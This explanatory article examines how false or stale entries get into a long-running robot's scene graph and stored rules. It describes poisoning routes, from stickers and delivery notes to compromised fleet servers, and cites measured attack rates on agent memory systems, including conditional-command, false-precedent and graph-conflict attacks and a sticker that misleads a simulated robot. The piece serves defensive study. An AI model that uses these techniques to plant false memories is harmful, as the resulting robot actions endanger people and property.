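# Poisoned scene graphs and remembered constraints in long-running robots

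## What does a long-running robot remember, and how does it use it?

A robot that works in one building for months builds up a record of the place. Some of the record comes from its cameras, which show where the shelves are, what stands on them, and which doors open. The rest comes from people, who tell the robot what it may and may not do or draw zones on a map. When a new job comes in, the planning software reads this record before the robot moves, so the robot doesn't have to search the building again each time. An attacker can target the record, because a false entry can keep affecting the robot's work long after the person who planted it has left.

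*Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes memory from training. Training changes a model's parameters, while memory keeps records for later reuse and can leave the parameters unchanged. A robot with excellent vision and planning models can therefore still act on a bad record, and retraining the models does not remove that record.

### What the record contains

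The plainest part is geometric. An occupancy grid marks each patch of floor as free or blocked, and a point cloud holds the measured surfaces of walls and furniture. That is enough for a robot to find its position and avoid collisions. It is not enough for "fetch the drum next to the office", since a grid contains no drums and no offices, a limit that Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues (2026), in *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments*, give as a main reason for richer maps. A *semantic map* attaches meanings, such as object labels, to locations. (A *voxel map* does this for small cubes of space.)

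A *scene graph* is a map stored as a network. Its nodes are objects, places and people, and its links are relations such as "on" or "inside". Giberna and colleagues write it as G = (O, E). Each object in O has a class (drum) and attributes (blue, full). Each link in E names the relation between two objects, giving triplets such as drum–on–pallet. Some systems keep all objects on one level, while others stack layers, from the raw surface mesh up through objects, places and rooms to the whole building. The layers let the planner choose a room before searching its contents.

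Recent systems also use the scene graph to store photographs, a log of which tasks failed on which object, and the preferences of the people nearby. *Could AI tell you where you left your keys?* (Zewe, 2026) describes an MIT framework that lets a robot recall detailed descriptions and locations of things it passed while exploring. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot used stored images to find medicine that was out of its view.

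A robot can also remember rules. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a navigation system that accepts instructions such as "reduce speed near the sofa." A language model rewrites each instruction in a template with five fields: the type of constraint, the object it concerns, a buffer distance, a forward speed limit and a turning speed limit. The robot keeps a list of active rules, capped in length, and links each rule to a lasting 3D record of the object. The template has no field for who gave the instruction or when it expires.

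Warehouse fleets can express zones through VDA 5050, a standard interface between mobile robots of different makes and the control system that directs them. Version 3.0, released in 2026 by the German automotive industry association VDA, adds areas with their own movement rules, such as restricted areas and one-way routes. The Robot Report also lists areas where the control system must grant authorization. A remembered rule or zone of any of these kinds is a *stored constraint*.

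A warehouse robot in its fourth month of work might have three bad entries in its memory. Its scene graph labels a drum of solvent "water". A rule that the site manager has withdrawn still allows the robot into aisle 4 without a human escort. A loading bay is marked "clear" when it isn't.

### From the camera to the planner

The drum's entry began as a patch of pixels. *MessyMem* (Banwasi, Muckelroy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford memory system for mobile robots with arms in enough detail to follow an observation through the whole system.

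1. A camera takes a colour image along with a depth reading for each pixel.
2. A segmentation model outlines every object that matches a preset list of category words.
3. The depth reading turns each outline into a position in the building.
4. The software looks for an existing node with the same label close by. If it finds one, it treats the sighting as the same object and adjusts the stored position by a running average. Otherwise it creates a new node.
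5. After the robot has handled something, a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text together) compares pictures from before, during and after the action. It writes what it infers into the node: this drawer opens, that cabinet is locked, there are scissors inside.
6. At each planning step the planner receives the whole graph as structured text, together with the current camera image and a few relevant old photographs, and chooses the next action.

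Step 4 is delicate because a chair in Monday's images may or may not be the chair in Friday's. *LT-Mem* (2026), a memory system for repeated visits to one place, handles this matching in its own stage, alongside detecting changes and choosing which entries to update. MessyMem's simpler rule can leave two nodes for the drum. If a better camera angle later yields the label "solvent", the new sighting does not match the node labelled "water", so the software creates a second node on the same spot and keeps the old one.

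A MessyMem node holds a label, a position, the frame in which the object first appeared, its contents if any, and a history of attempted tasks. Each property has a value, a confidence score and a source, which is either perception or interaction. When new evidence contradicts a property, the new value overwrites the old one. MessyMem keeps the photographs, however, so they still show a cabinet's earlier state after the text about it has changed.

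This kind of memory helps a robot get much more done. Banwasi and colleagues ran 25 household tasks in a row in a simulated kitchen, over more than three hours. The full system reached 80.0% task progress, compared with 49.1% for a graph with only labels and positions. This is a strong reason to expect such memories in working robots. But it is weak evidence about months of service, because the median age of the old evidence the system used was about an hour, and the software reset object identities between trials.

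### When an entry changes

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, storing the robot's memory in text files. Each person has a file of facts, such as a vegetarian diet, with separate entries for standing prohibitions. A scene file has one section per place, with an inventory and a description. The software tries to leave out temporary requests, so it should save "always cook 2 eggs from now on" but not "no salt this time". A new value replaces the old one under the same heading, and when a person withdraws a preference, the software deletes the line.

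CarryOn changes scene entries only on the evidence of an observation. If the robot sees something that contradicts its memory, a validator rejects the planner's plans until one includes an update. In one run on a real robot, the scene file listed a carrot under a lid. The robot lifted the lid, found meat, replaced the entry and declined to serve the meat to a vegetarian. Wang and colleagues also tested updates in simulated planning, with no physical execution, by moving objects while leaving the old locations in memory. The system both wrote the new location and removed the old one in 76 of 88 trials with text requests and 77 of 88 with image requests, so the memory was still wrong in roughly one trial in eight.

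*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third design, Thea, and runs it on three kinds of real robot. Thea is a *harness*, the software around a language model that supplies it with tools, context and checks. Each object node in its scene graph holds an identifier, a label, a centre point, a size, a confidence score, the time of the last sighting and a link to an image. Before every decision, the language model reads a short brief that lists each object with its rough position, its confidence score and how recently it was seen. The model can query the graph for anything the brief leaves out.

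Thea's perception software writes sightings straight into the graph, but the result of an action goes in only after a separate evaluator has confirmed it from current images and a description of success. A failed grasp should therefore not leave a record that the robot is holding the cup. The evaluator averaged 93.3% accuracy on 90 checkpoints, and every error was a false success, so some failed actions will still be recorded as successes. The evaluator also does not check sightings, so it would not catch a misleading label on a drum, which enters the graph as a sighting.

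In Thea, the rules of a workspace can be stored in a text file that anyone with access can edit, without retraining or new code. Thea saves preferences to a memory file at the end of each task, when a language model scores candidate lessons and the harness keeps those above a threshold.

### Safety filters that depend on the map

Many robots have a *safety filter* between the planner and the motors, which checks each proposed motion against a set of constraints and changes it as little as needed to satisfy them. Most filters rely on constraints that engineers supply in advance, and these are usually geometric, such as not hitting the table or the robot's own body. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds constraints that depend on what the objects are. Its software builds a semantic map of the scene, gives each object the best-fitting label from a fixed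 list, and asks a language model what would be unsafe, given that label and whatever the robot arm is carrying. For a cup of water and a laptop, the output includes the pair "laptop, above", so the filter keeps the cup out of the space over the laptop, though it would allow a dry sponge there.

The language model in this design works from the label and a short description of the scene. If the map labeled the laptop as a "book", the model might never produce the warning about the space above it. The collision constraints would still hold, because Brunke and colleagues derive them from measured surfaces. A robot with the wrong label for the drum can therefore still avoid bumping into it but no longer have a constraint that keeps it away from a heater.

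Checks on whole plans can also depend on what the robot has stored. The system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) passes a stored graph to a language model that writes the safety specification. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns six general principles into concrete rules for the objects in the robot's symbolic record of the world. The model writes these rules before it reads the user's instruction, and it writes a rule about knives only if the record contains a knife.

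Other designs rely mainly on what the robot senses now. The robot in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) starts with no map. A vision-language model infers from the camera image, for example, that a wet floor sign makes the area around it dangerous, and passes that area to the filter. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for robot arms, with pairs of objects that should not come together. Thea's filter takes a fresh reading of the distance to nearby obstacles before the base moves. These designs rely much less on old entries, but they miss whatever the sensors cannot pick up at that moment. Ravichandran and colleagues say that their guarantee requires perception to identify an unsafe region before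 the robot enters it.

### Poisoned or stale, permissive or restrictive

A *poisoned entry* is a false entry that someone deliberately caused the robot to store. A *stale entry* was true when the robot stored it but no longer is, which can happen without any attack. Giberna and colleagues give relocated furniture as the standard case. The robot never observes the move and only sees a chair in a new place. An entry can also be false because the vision model misread an object, in which case it is neither poisoned nor stale.

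Each of the three warehouse entries could have come about either way.

| Entry in memory | Stale if | Poisoned if |
|---|---|---|
| Drum: "water" | Staff refilled a water drum with solvent | Someone changed the sticker to mislead the robot |
| Aisle 4: no escort needed | The withdrawal never reached the robot's memory | Someone entered the old rule again on purpose |
| Loading bay: "clear" | Goods arrived after the robot last looked | Someone marked the bay clear while knowing it was not |

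The stored text may be identical in both columns, so a planner cannot tell from an entry's wording which case it is in. Poisoning is harder to correct than ordinary change, because an attacker can choose which object to falsify and when, and can leave the sticker in place to mislead the second look as well. The published tests of MessyMem, CarryOn and Thea cover only ordinary change and ordinary error, so CarryOn's 76 out of 88 probably overstates how well it would do against poisoning.

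Entries can also be permissive or restrictive. A *permissive entry*, such as "this floor is clear", allows more action. A *restrictive entry*, such as "solvent here, keep away", forbids or limits action. A false permissive entry can send the robot into harm, while a false restrictive entry mostly prevents useful work, for example by closing an aisle that was fine. However, a blocked route can also be dangerous if the robot is needed on the other side.

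False restrictions tend to persist, and MessyMem shows how this can happen without an attacker. Its vision-language model is instructed to prefer "locked" when the images leave it unclear whether a drawer is locked or the gripper just missed the handle. Its simulation planner is instructed not to try a similar action on an object after a failure. A drawer wrongly marked as locked may then stay that way, because the robot stops trying it and gathers no new evidence. A robot acting on a false permission does gather new evidence, but only after entering a place it should have avoided, such as the loading bay.

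Some entries are hard to classify as permissive or restrictive because their effect depends on the robot's task. A false "water" label on a drum of solvent contains no permission, but it acts as a permissive entry near a heater, where "solvent" would have triggered a warning. The same label is restrictive near a laptop, because a filter like that of Brunke and colleagues would keep the drum away.

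### Why many tasks read the same entry

Robots store information so that they can reuse it. The usual motive, given in *PORTER* (2026), a paper on how robots can retain large scene graphs, is that an object perceived today may become useful minutes, days or tasks later. The systems above also read much of their store at once. MessyMem gives the planner the full graph at every planning step. CarryOn includes both its user files and its scene file in the planner's input on every request. Thea's brief shortens the description of each object but keeps every object in the list.

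The drum's entry can affect tasks that never mention the drum. On Tuesday a supervisor asks the robot to top up the floor scrubber, and the planner finds the drum listed nearby as "water". On Thursday someone else asks it to clear space beside the heater, and nothing in the entry stops the planner from stacking the drum there. Neither person has met the attacker or knows that the entry exists. The robot also adds entries as it works. If it fills the scrubber from the drum, it may store a new entry that the scrubber's tank holds water, and correcting the drum's label later would not change that entry.

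## How can a false entry get into the robot's memory?

A long-running robot writes to its memory all day from what it sees, hears and reads, so an attacker who controls one of those inputs may be able to plant a false entry and rarely needs to break into the memory itself. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) maps the inputs of a ground robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. It assumes that no attacker can run code on the system at the start. The remaining threats are a malicious or unwitting user, a compromised web service, someone who changes what a camera sees, someone on the same wireless network, and someone who can fit hardware between the camera and the onboard computer. The paper doesn't test any attacks on a robot, but its analysis helps in working out what access each route into the memory requires.

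### The write routes

| Write route | Access the attacker needs | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Something in the robot's view | Entry to the building, or a parcel delivered there | A "water" sticker on the solvent drum |
| A spoken or typed claim | A voice or account that the robot takes instructions from | A visitor states that aisle 4 no longer needs an escort |
| A document or message | A way to get text to the planning software, from anywhere | A delivery note lists the drum's contents as water |
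| The robot's own summary | Nothing beyond one of the routes above | The task log repeats the note, and the summary keeps it as a fact |
| Another robot's map | One poisoned or compromised robot in the fleet | A second robot copies the entry that marks the loading bay "clear" |
| The fleet or map server | A login, or a flaw that makes a login unnecessary | Someone redraws the loading bay as clear for every robot |

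The camera route needs no account and no network connection. In MessyMem, for example, no person approves a sighting before it becomes a node. The attacker's difficulty is physical. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, a survey, point out that such an attack can be harmless in one position or light and dangerous in another. On the other hand, a sticker can stay on the drum for weeks while the robot drives past it from every side. (The next section covers an experiment with stickers.)

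A person can plant a false entry more easily when the memory does not record who made each claim. In the *From Words to Safety* template, a visitor's rule about aisle 4 would look the same as the site manager's.

A false entry can get into the memory through an email, a delivery note or a web page that the planning software reads as part of a job. The attacker can be in another country and does not need to know which robot will read the text. Most published measurements are of this route, and they were made on software agents, which are language models that carry out office tasks with tools such as email and a file system.

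Such agents also write to memory when they summarise their own work. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent compresses its history into a few notes when a session ends or the history grows too long. The instructions for this step usually don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, so the summary can turn "The delivery note lists the drum as water" into "the drum holds water". Repeating a claim helps the attacker, because the model tends to treat repeated claims as important.

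Some agents also save a completed task as a procedure. Dash and colleagues consider this a higher-impact target because the agent later follows the procedure step by step. If the agent refines its procedures with use, it counts every run that ends without an error as confirmation of all the steps, including the one the attacker added. Thea, the robot harness from the previous section, also saves lessons at the end of each task, so a false entry can get into a robot's memory this way.

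When robots share a map, a false entry that enters by any of these routes can spread from one robot to the others. One robot reads the sticker, and the others receive the node without passing the drum. Nagaraja and colleagues do not analyze coordination between robots, and the nearest measurements come from software agents that share a graph.

The server is the most powerful route. An attacker who can write to it can add a zone directly and send it to the whole fleet, without going through a camera or language model that might misread or reject it.

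### Documented flaws in robot servers

Several robot makers have left their servers open to unauthorized users. *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, a 2022 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers the server that controls TUG robots in hospitals. Before version 24, a person with no login could connect to the server, take control of the robots and create new administrator accounts. CISA gave the control flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and knew of no public exploit.

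In a more recent case, Yarbo, a Chinese maker of robot lawnmowers, built the same login details into every copy of its phone app. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-10557* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, anyone could extract these details, follow the data stream of every Yarbo robot in the world and send commands to any robot whose serial number they knew. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), a companion record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, adds that the data stream disclosed the serial numbers. It also warns that removing the shared login from the app would not be enough, because the cloud service let any valid login reach the whole fleet. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) lists operational commands to the fleet among the possible consequences. A month earlier, the security researcher Andreas Makris had controlled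 the mowers from Germany and nearly run over a journalist in the United States, according to OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026).

The software that runs indoor fleets also has flaws. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MSA-16* describes one in the company's robots and its fleet software before version 3.0.0 that let a logged-in user run any command on the underlying operating system by sending a crafted request. That user could presumably also change stored map files, which makes this the flaw closest to map poisoning. Rockwell Automation's *OTTO® Fleet Manager* (2026), published in August, reports weak protection of stored passwords, which helps only an attacker who has already obtained the password data.

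Sources outside vendors and governments report similar weaknesses. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, bobdahacker's own account of the hack, reports that anyone with a valid login token could send any of Pudu's service robots anywhere and change its settings. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* describes a DJI customer whose login also let him view the maps and live camera feeds of nearly 7,000 other vacuums. The article does not report that anyone changed a map.

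The evidence that outsiders could command robots and change their settings is good, but the evidence that they could poison a map is only indirect. The Aethon advisory and the NIST record cover accounts and commands, and neither mentions stored maps. However, in a fleet where administrators draw the zones, an intruder with an administrator account can draw them too. Updating the software would keep new intruders out but would not remove a false zone that an earlier intruder had drawn.

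### Written, retrieved, used

An attack starts with getting an entry into the store. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) divides the full attack into three stages and measures each one.

- **Written:** the store ends up with an entry that carries the attacker's meaning, though perhaps in other words.
- **Retrieved:** during a later task, the software puts that entry in front of the model that plans or answers.
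- **Used:** the model acts on the entry in the way the attacker wanted.

The chance that a complete attack succeeds is a product:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(used, given retrieved)

If, to use invented rates, the robot writes 60% of false entries to memory, retrieves 90% of those, and acts on 50% of the ones it retrieves, then 27% of attacks succeed (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27).

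The 27% figure covers a single later task, but a robot that runs for months performs many. Suppose the entry could cause any of five later tasks to go wrong, and that the tasks are independent. Once the entry is in the store, each task has a 45% chance of going wrong (0.9 × 0.5), and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%. The overall chance therefore rises from 27% to about 57%, just under the 60% chance that the entry is written. Real tasks are not independent, since a planner that ignored the entry on Monday may ignore it on Tuesday for the same reason. Even so, the longer the robot runs, the more the result depends on whether the entry was written at all.

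A false entry must be written to memory and later retrieved, and changes that help at one stage can hurt at the other. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four existing attacks on four memory systems for software agents, using 100 sampled cases. When the attacker reworded the text to make it easier for later searches to find, the average write rate fell from 59.4% to 47.3% because the added search terms crowded out the false claim.

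The memory software also interferes with the attack because it rarely stores text word for word. Later searches found the attacker's text 93.1% of the time when Zang and colleagues placed the original directly in the store, but 77.9% of the time when the memory software processed it first. An attacker who tests a text against a search engine may therefore be testing a different text from the one the software stores.

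### Six kinds of attack on software agents

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 cases across seven kinds of work, including email, web browsing, calendars and file handling. Each case places the attacker's text in material that the agent processes during an ordinary task. A language model judge then checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's meaning. The agent later receives a related request in a separate session, and the judge checks whether the response follows the planted entry, which tests retrieval and use together.

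The tests covered two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. In the table, "used" is the share of written entries that influenced the later session.

| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw: written / used | HERMES: written / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | A direct instruction to remember something | 18.25% / 44.23% | 42.67% / 86.33% |
| Conditional command | An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common affirmative reply | 67.89% / 13.79% | 76.00% / 92.76% |
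| Salience-driven compaction | A claim repeated until the summary keeps it | 45.10% / 11.31% | 85.17% / 69.86% |
| Policy-conformant fact | A plausible false fact with no instruction | 8.33% / 5.93% | 64.50% / 42.12% |
| False precedent | An invented record of a past success | 31.67% / 11.72% | 73.33% / 35.45% |
| Skill procedure | A task with a bad step that the agent saves as a procedure | Not applicable | 58.33% / 61.67% |
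| Average | | 34.25% / 17.40% | 66.67% / 64.70% |

Multiplying each pair of rates and averaging the results gives a complete attack about 5% of the time on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. The write rate alone can be misleading. OpenClaw wrote conditional commands nearly four times as often as explicit ones, but used them so much less often that their complete attack rates are similar, at about 9% and 8%.

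Both systems ran on the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference between them comes from the memory software. HERMES saves information more freely than OpenClaw and summarises sooner. It also loads its memory into every new session automatically, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that make an agent better at long jobs also make it easier to poison.

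They then tried four filters to catch hidden instructions in incoming text. The filter with the best overall balance detected 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information. A false "water" label contains no command either, so such a filter probably wouldn't help much with the drum.

The numbers come from a single language model, and in the email, Slack and web cases the attacker's text arrived as a block marked as untrusted external data, not through the agent's own tools. The rates could be higher or lower in real use.

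### Memories that wait

Pulipaka and colleagues studied *sleeper memory poisoning*, in which a document plants a false memory about the user that has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. They built 700 test cases by pairing false memories with 15 kinds of documents, such as news articles, code and patents. The memory was meant to change the assistant's conversation or beliefs in 500 cases and its actions in the other 200. An automated search produced reusable attack text, so the attacker did not have to write new text for every document.

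The write rates varied widely. When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the conversational memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% of those and only 6.5% of the memories about actions. GPT-5.5's rate dropped when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with memory set-ups modelled on those of Claude and Gemini, so a write rate depends on both the model and the software around it. As a check, they took some attacks that had already worked and tried them by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22.

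For the later stages, the team added false memories directly to the store so they could also test models that had rarely written one themselves. In simulated agent tasks, the memory software retrieved the false entry for 94–98% of related requests and 13–18% of unrelated ones. When the software retrieved the entry for a related request, the models took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases.

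Complete attacks, which that last range does not measure, succeeded on related requests in 3.0–66.0% of the action cases and 41.0–73.9% of the conversational ones, depending on the model. On unrelated requests, they never succeeded in more than 5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows why the ranges differ so much. It acted on 60% of the poisoned memories it was shown, but it wrote so few that a complete attack would seldom have worked.

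### Conflicting links in a shared graph

In a graph memory, a false sentence also has to become a link attached to the right node, or later searches will miss it. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Mem0, a memory system for software agents, with several users sharing one graph. The attacker sends one ordinary message from an ordinary account. Mem0 extracts from it a relation with the same subject and type as a true one but a different value. A warehouse equivalent would be drum–contains–water next to drum–contains–solvent. Mem0 keeps both relations, and when another user asks about that subject, it passes both to the language model without resolving the conflict.

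Luo and colleagues tested the attack with 565 questions and tasks in medicine, shopping and simulated tool use. The false relation entered the graph and joined the right part of it in 95.8% of cases. The software retrieved it in 94.8%, and the agent gave the attacker's answer in 93.8%. Each figure is a share of all cases, so the complete attack succeeded 93.8% of the time.

A plain false claim, sent through the same kind of account, succeeded in only 28.9% of cases, so most of the attack's success came from fitting the claim to the graph's structure. The agents still answered 97.3% of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 98.4% without an attack, so other users would have had little reason to suspect anything. In a smaller test on Graphiti, another graph system, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases.

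This is the closest available measurement for robots that share a map, but the conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the target question in advance. The graph was also small, starting with 20 unrelated interactions and one true statement about the subject. Doubling the unrelated interactions to 40 made little difference. In a real warehouse, hundreds of correct sightings might support a drum's label.

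A robot's memory may also merge evidence differently. When MessyMem overwrites a property, the planner gets only the latest value, with no sign of a conflict. When it keeps two nodes for the same drum, the planner has to choose between them, much as Mem0's language model does.

### When the memory belongs to a robot

All of these rates come from agents that read text, and they transfer unevenly to robots.

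When a false entry comes through the camera, the robot may store it without a language model deciding whether to, as in Thea, so the caution that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse many false memories would not apply. A sticker has to fool a detector instead, and rates for documents and emails can't be used to estimate how often it will.

Retrieval is probably easier for the attacker, because MessyMem, CarryOn and Thea load so much of their memory for every task. They resemble HERMES more than OpenClaw in this. Pulipaka and colleagues found a low retrieval rate for unrelated requests, but that would give these robots little protection. Even when retrieved, the false entry would still have no effect on most unrelated jobs.

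A robot has a chance to correct a false memory because it goes back and looks again. It may pass the drum every day, whereas an assistant with a false memory of its user's preferences may never come across evidence against it. A false label therefore has to survive until the robot uses it in a task, which adds a fourth factor to the product. Looking again helps much less with a false rule, because nothing in aisle 4 shows whether the site manager still requires an escort. So false rules may well last longer than false labels, unless the attacker leaves the sticker in place.

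A robot can also strengthen a false entry by acting on it. If the robot fills the floor scrubber from the mislabelled drum and the pump runs normally, the log records a success, and the next summary may recommend that drum for the job. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists repeated unsafe behaviour among the dangers of memory poisoning in robots. Liu and colleagues describe a similar loop for hidden triggers in a robot's training data, where the robot stores the result of the attack as legitimate experience.

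## How does a false object label become a wrong physical action?

A false label leads to a wrong physical action only if the perception software writes it into the map, it stays there until a task uses it, and the planner turns it into an action the robot can carry out. Researchers have tested the first and third steps, mostly in simulation. The outcome of the second can largely be calculated, because mapping software follows fixed rules when a new sighting contradicts an old one.

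### A sticker in a simulated house

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested whether a printed word could make a household robot pick up the wrong thing. The robot worked in Habitat, a simulator of furnished homes, on tasks from the HomeRobot benchmark. In each task, or episode, it had to find a named object, pick it up, carry it to a named place and put it down. The attacker is someone like a visitor, who is briefly in the house and can guess what people ask the robot to fetch, but can't access its software.

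An object's label passes through four pieces of software:

1. DETIC, an object detector, draws a box and an outline around each object in the camera image and suggests a label. A depth reading gives the object's position.
2. CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, scores how well the picture inside each box matches the name of the object the user asked for. If the best score passes 0.28, the software discards DETIC's label for that object and marks it as the goal. The position and outline still come from DETIC.
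3. A voxel map, made of 5 cm cubes, stores the label at that position.
4. A controller works through four stages (go to the object, pick, go to the destination, place). On every cycle it reads the stored label and sends the robot to the matching position.

The weak point is CLIP, which learned to give similar numerical codes to images and texts that belong together. A picture of the printed word "cup" can therefore score well against the text "cup" whatever else is in the picture. A stricter threshold would not help. In runs without stickers, wrong objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25 and the right ones between 0.28 and 0.30. But a sticker with the right word scores in the same range as the real object, so any threshold that rejects the sticker also rejects the cup.

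In each test, Iranmanesh and Liu put one sticker naming the goal object on a flat surface along the robot's likely route. The sticker faced the robot and was closer to its starting point than the real object was. They left the real object in place and counted the attack as a success if the robot picked up anything else.

The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 episodes, or 67.8%. In 37 of the 40, the robot picked up the sticker. In the other three, it picked up a knife, because the knife partly hid the sticker and the word showed in the background of the knife's box. The robot completed the delivery with the wrong object in 7 of the 40 episodes. In the remaining 33, it carried the wrong object to the destination but failed to put it down. It had also failed to put down the right object before the attack.

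In the 19 failed attacks, the sticker's score apparently never passed 0.28, because of the viewing angle, something blocking the view, or a badly placed box. The robot then behaved exactly as it had without a sticker. In terms of the earlier formula for a complete attack, the robot therefore wrote the false entry to the map in about two thirds of cases and made a wrong pick every time it did.

### Why one label was enough

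Once the map held the label, the software did not check again what the object was. In several episodes the robot scored the sticker early, explored the house for several seconds, and then came back to pick the sticker up. It didn't need to see the sticker in between because the controller steered by the stored position.

The sticker was in view again at the moment of the pick, but the command came from the stored label. Iranmanesh and Liu suggest running the classifier once more just before the grasp, and did not test this. With the sticker still in place, the same classifier would probably make the same mistake. (A later section covers fresh looks in general.)

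Nobody removed the sticker between the first sighting and the pick, so the study does not show directly what happens after an attacker removes it. The design suggests that the robot would still go to the stored position. If the sticker had been on a bottle of bleach and had since fallen off, the robot would presumably take the bleach. The false label also lasted for only one episode, and no robot received a second task while the label was in its map. That case matters most for a robot that works in one building for months.

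The 59 episodes came from a set of 1,199. Without any attack, the robot completed all four stages in only 10 of the 1,199 and failed only at the final placement in another 49. In 860 it never found the object. Iranmanesh and Liu excluded every episode in which the robot failed before placement, because they could not have told whether the sticker or the robot's ordinary weakness caused the failure. This is a sensible way to isolate the cause, and because they used every episode that qualified, they treat 67.8% as exact for this set. The figure is a much less precise estimate for other homes, since even a random sample of 59 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 78%.

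Iranmanesh and Liu also had to modify the robot to make it vulnerable. The standard HomeRobot software uses DETIC alone, which does not respond to printed words in this way, so the sticker would have had no effect. They added CLIP to imitate other robot systems that depend on it, and they report fooling one of those, EmbCLIP, in navigation tasks. The simulator also tests a grasp only by checking that the robot is close enough, whereas a real gripper might struggle to lift a paper sticker off a table. The study is therefore better evidence that a false label can change where a robot goes than that the robot will do damage once it gets there.

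### Which models a sticker fools

The result depends heavily on the choice of vision model. For *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), nine people produced 1,162 images by photographing objects next to sticky notes on which they had written an unrelated word. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Across 99 models similar to CLIP, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on the same photographs with the writing covered.

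| Model | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14 (OpenAI's version) | 99.14% | 40.14% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.22% | 81.40% |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.09% | 39.50% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

The two LLaVA models use the same CLIP component to process images, so the larger language model in one of them probably accounts for much of the difference. Training data also matters, since versions of one model design scored from 68% to 92% with the writing visible, depending on the images they were trained on. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a robot's owner would have to test the particular model in the robot.

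Westerhoff and colleagues also added the words to the photographs digitally. For CLIP-like models, the digital and handwritten versions had the same outcome in about 85% of images on average. This gives some support for testing stickers in a simulator, as Iranmanesh and Liu did.

One fix is to make the vision model less sensitive to writing. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) look for the attention heads in CLIP that mostly carry information about text. (Attention heads are the components that pass information between parts of the image.) They weaken or switch off those heads without retraining the model, and report substantially better recognition of objects with misleading words on them.

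This would probably help with the cup, which looks nothing like the word on the sticker. It would not help with the solvent drum, because a drum of solvent and a drum of water can look identical, and the printed label may be the only evidence of the contents that a camera can get. A model that ignored writing could not tell the drums apart. If the model read the false sticker perfectly, it would store "water" every time, much as a new employee would believe the label.

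Iranmanesh and Liu propose a different precaution, also untested. The software would detect printed text in an object's bounding box and request a second check before writing anything to the map. In a warehouse, that rule would flag every labelled drum, whether or not the label was accurate, so its value would depend on the second check. That check could use a barcode linked to the stock database, which would be harder to fake than a word unless the attacker could also swap the barcode.

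### How long the label lasts after the sticker is gone

If someone removes the sticker from the drum, the solvent label underneath is visible again. The software's rule for combining sightings then determines how soon the map recovers.

In the simulated house, a single score above the threshold was enough to write the label. Many maps instead accumulate evidence over many frames. *Recursive Bayesian updating*, which *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), a survey, calls a foundational technique for this, keeps a probability for each possible label and adjusts it with every new frame. The calculation is easiest to follow with odds. If p is the probability that the drum holds water, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each frame multiplies them by a factor:

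new odds = old odds × (how likely this frame is if the drum holds water ÷ how likely it is if the drum holds solvent)

Assume that the drum can hold only water or solvent, that the robot starts with even odds, and that each frame multiplies the odds of the label it shows by 4. After ten frames with the false sticker, the odds for "water" are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Each clean frame divides them by 4, so ten clean frames bring the odds back to even and the eleventh makes "solvent" more likely. If the robot passes the drum once a day and gets two usable frames each time, it needs six daily visits to reach that point. A planner that uses the likelier label would treat the drum as water for most of that week.

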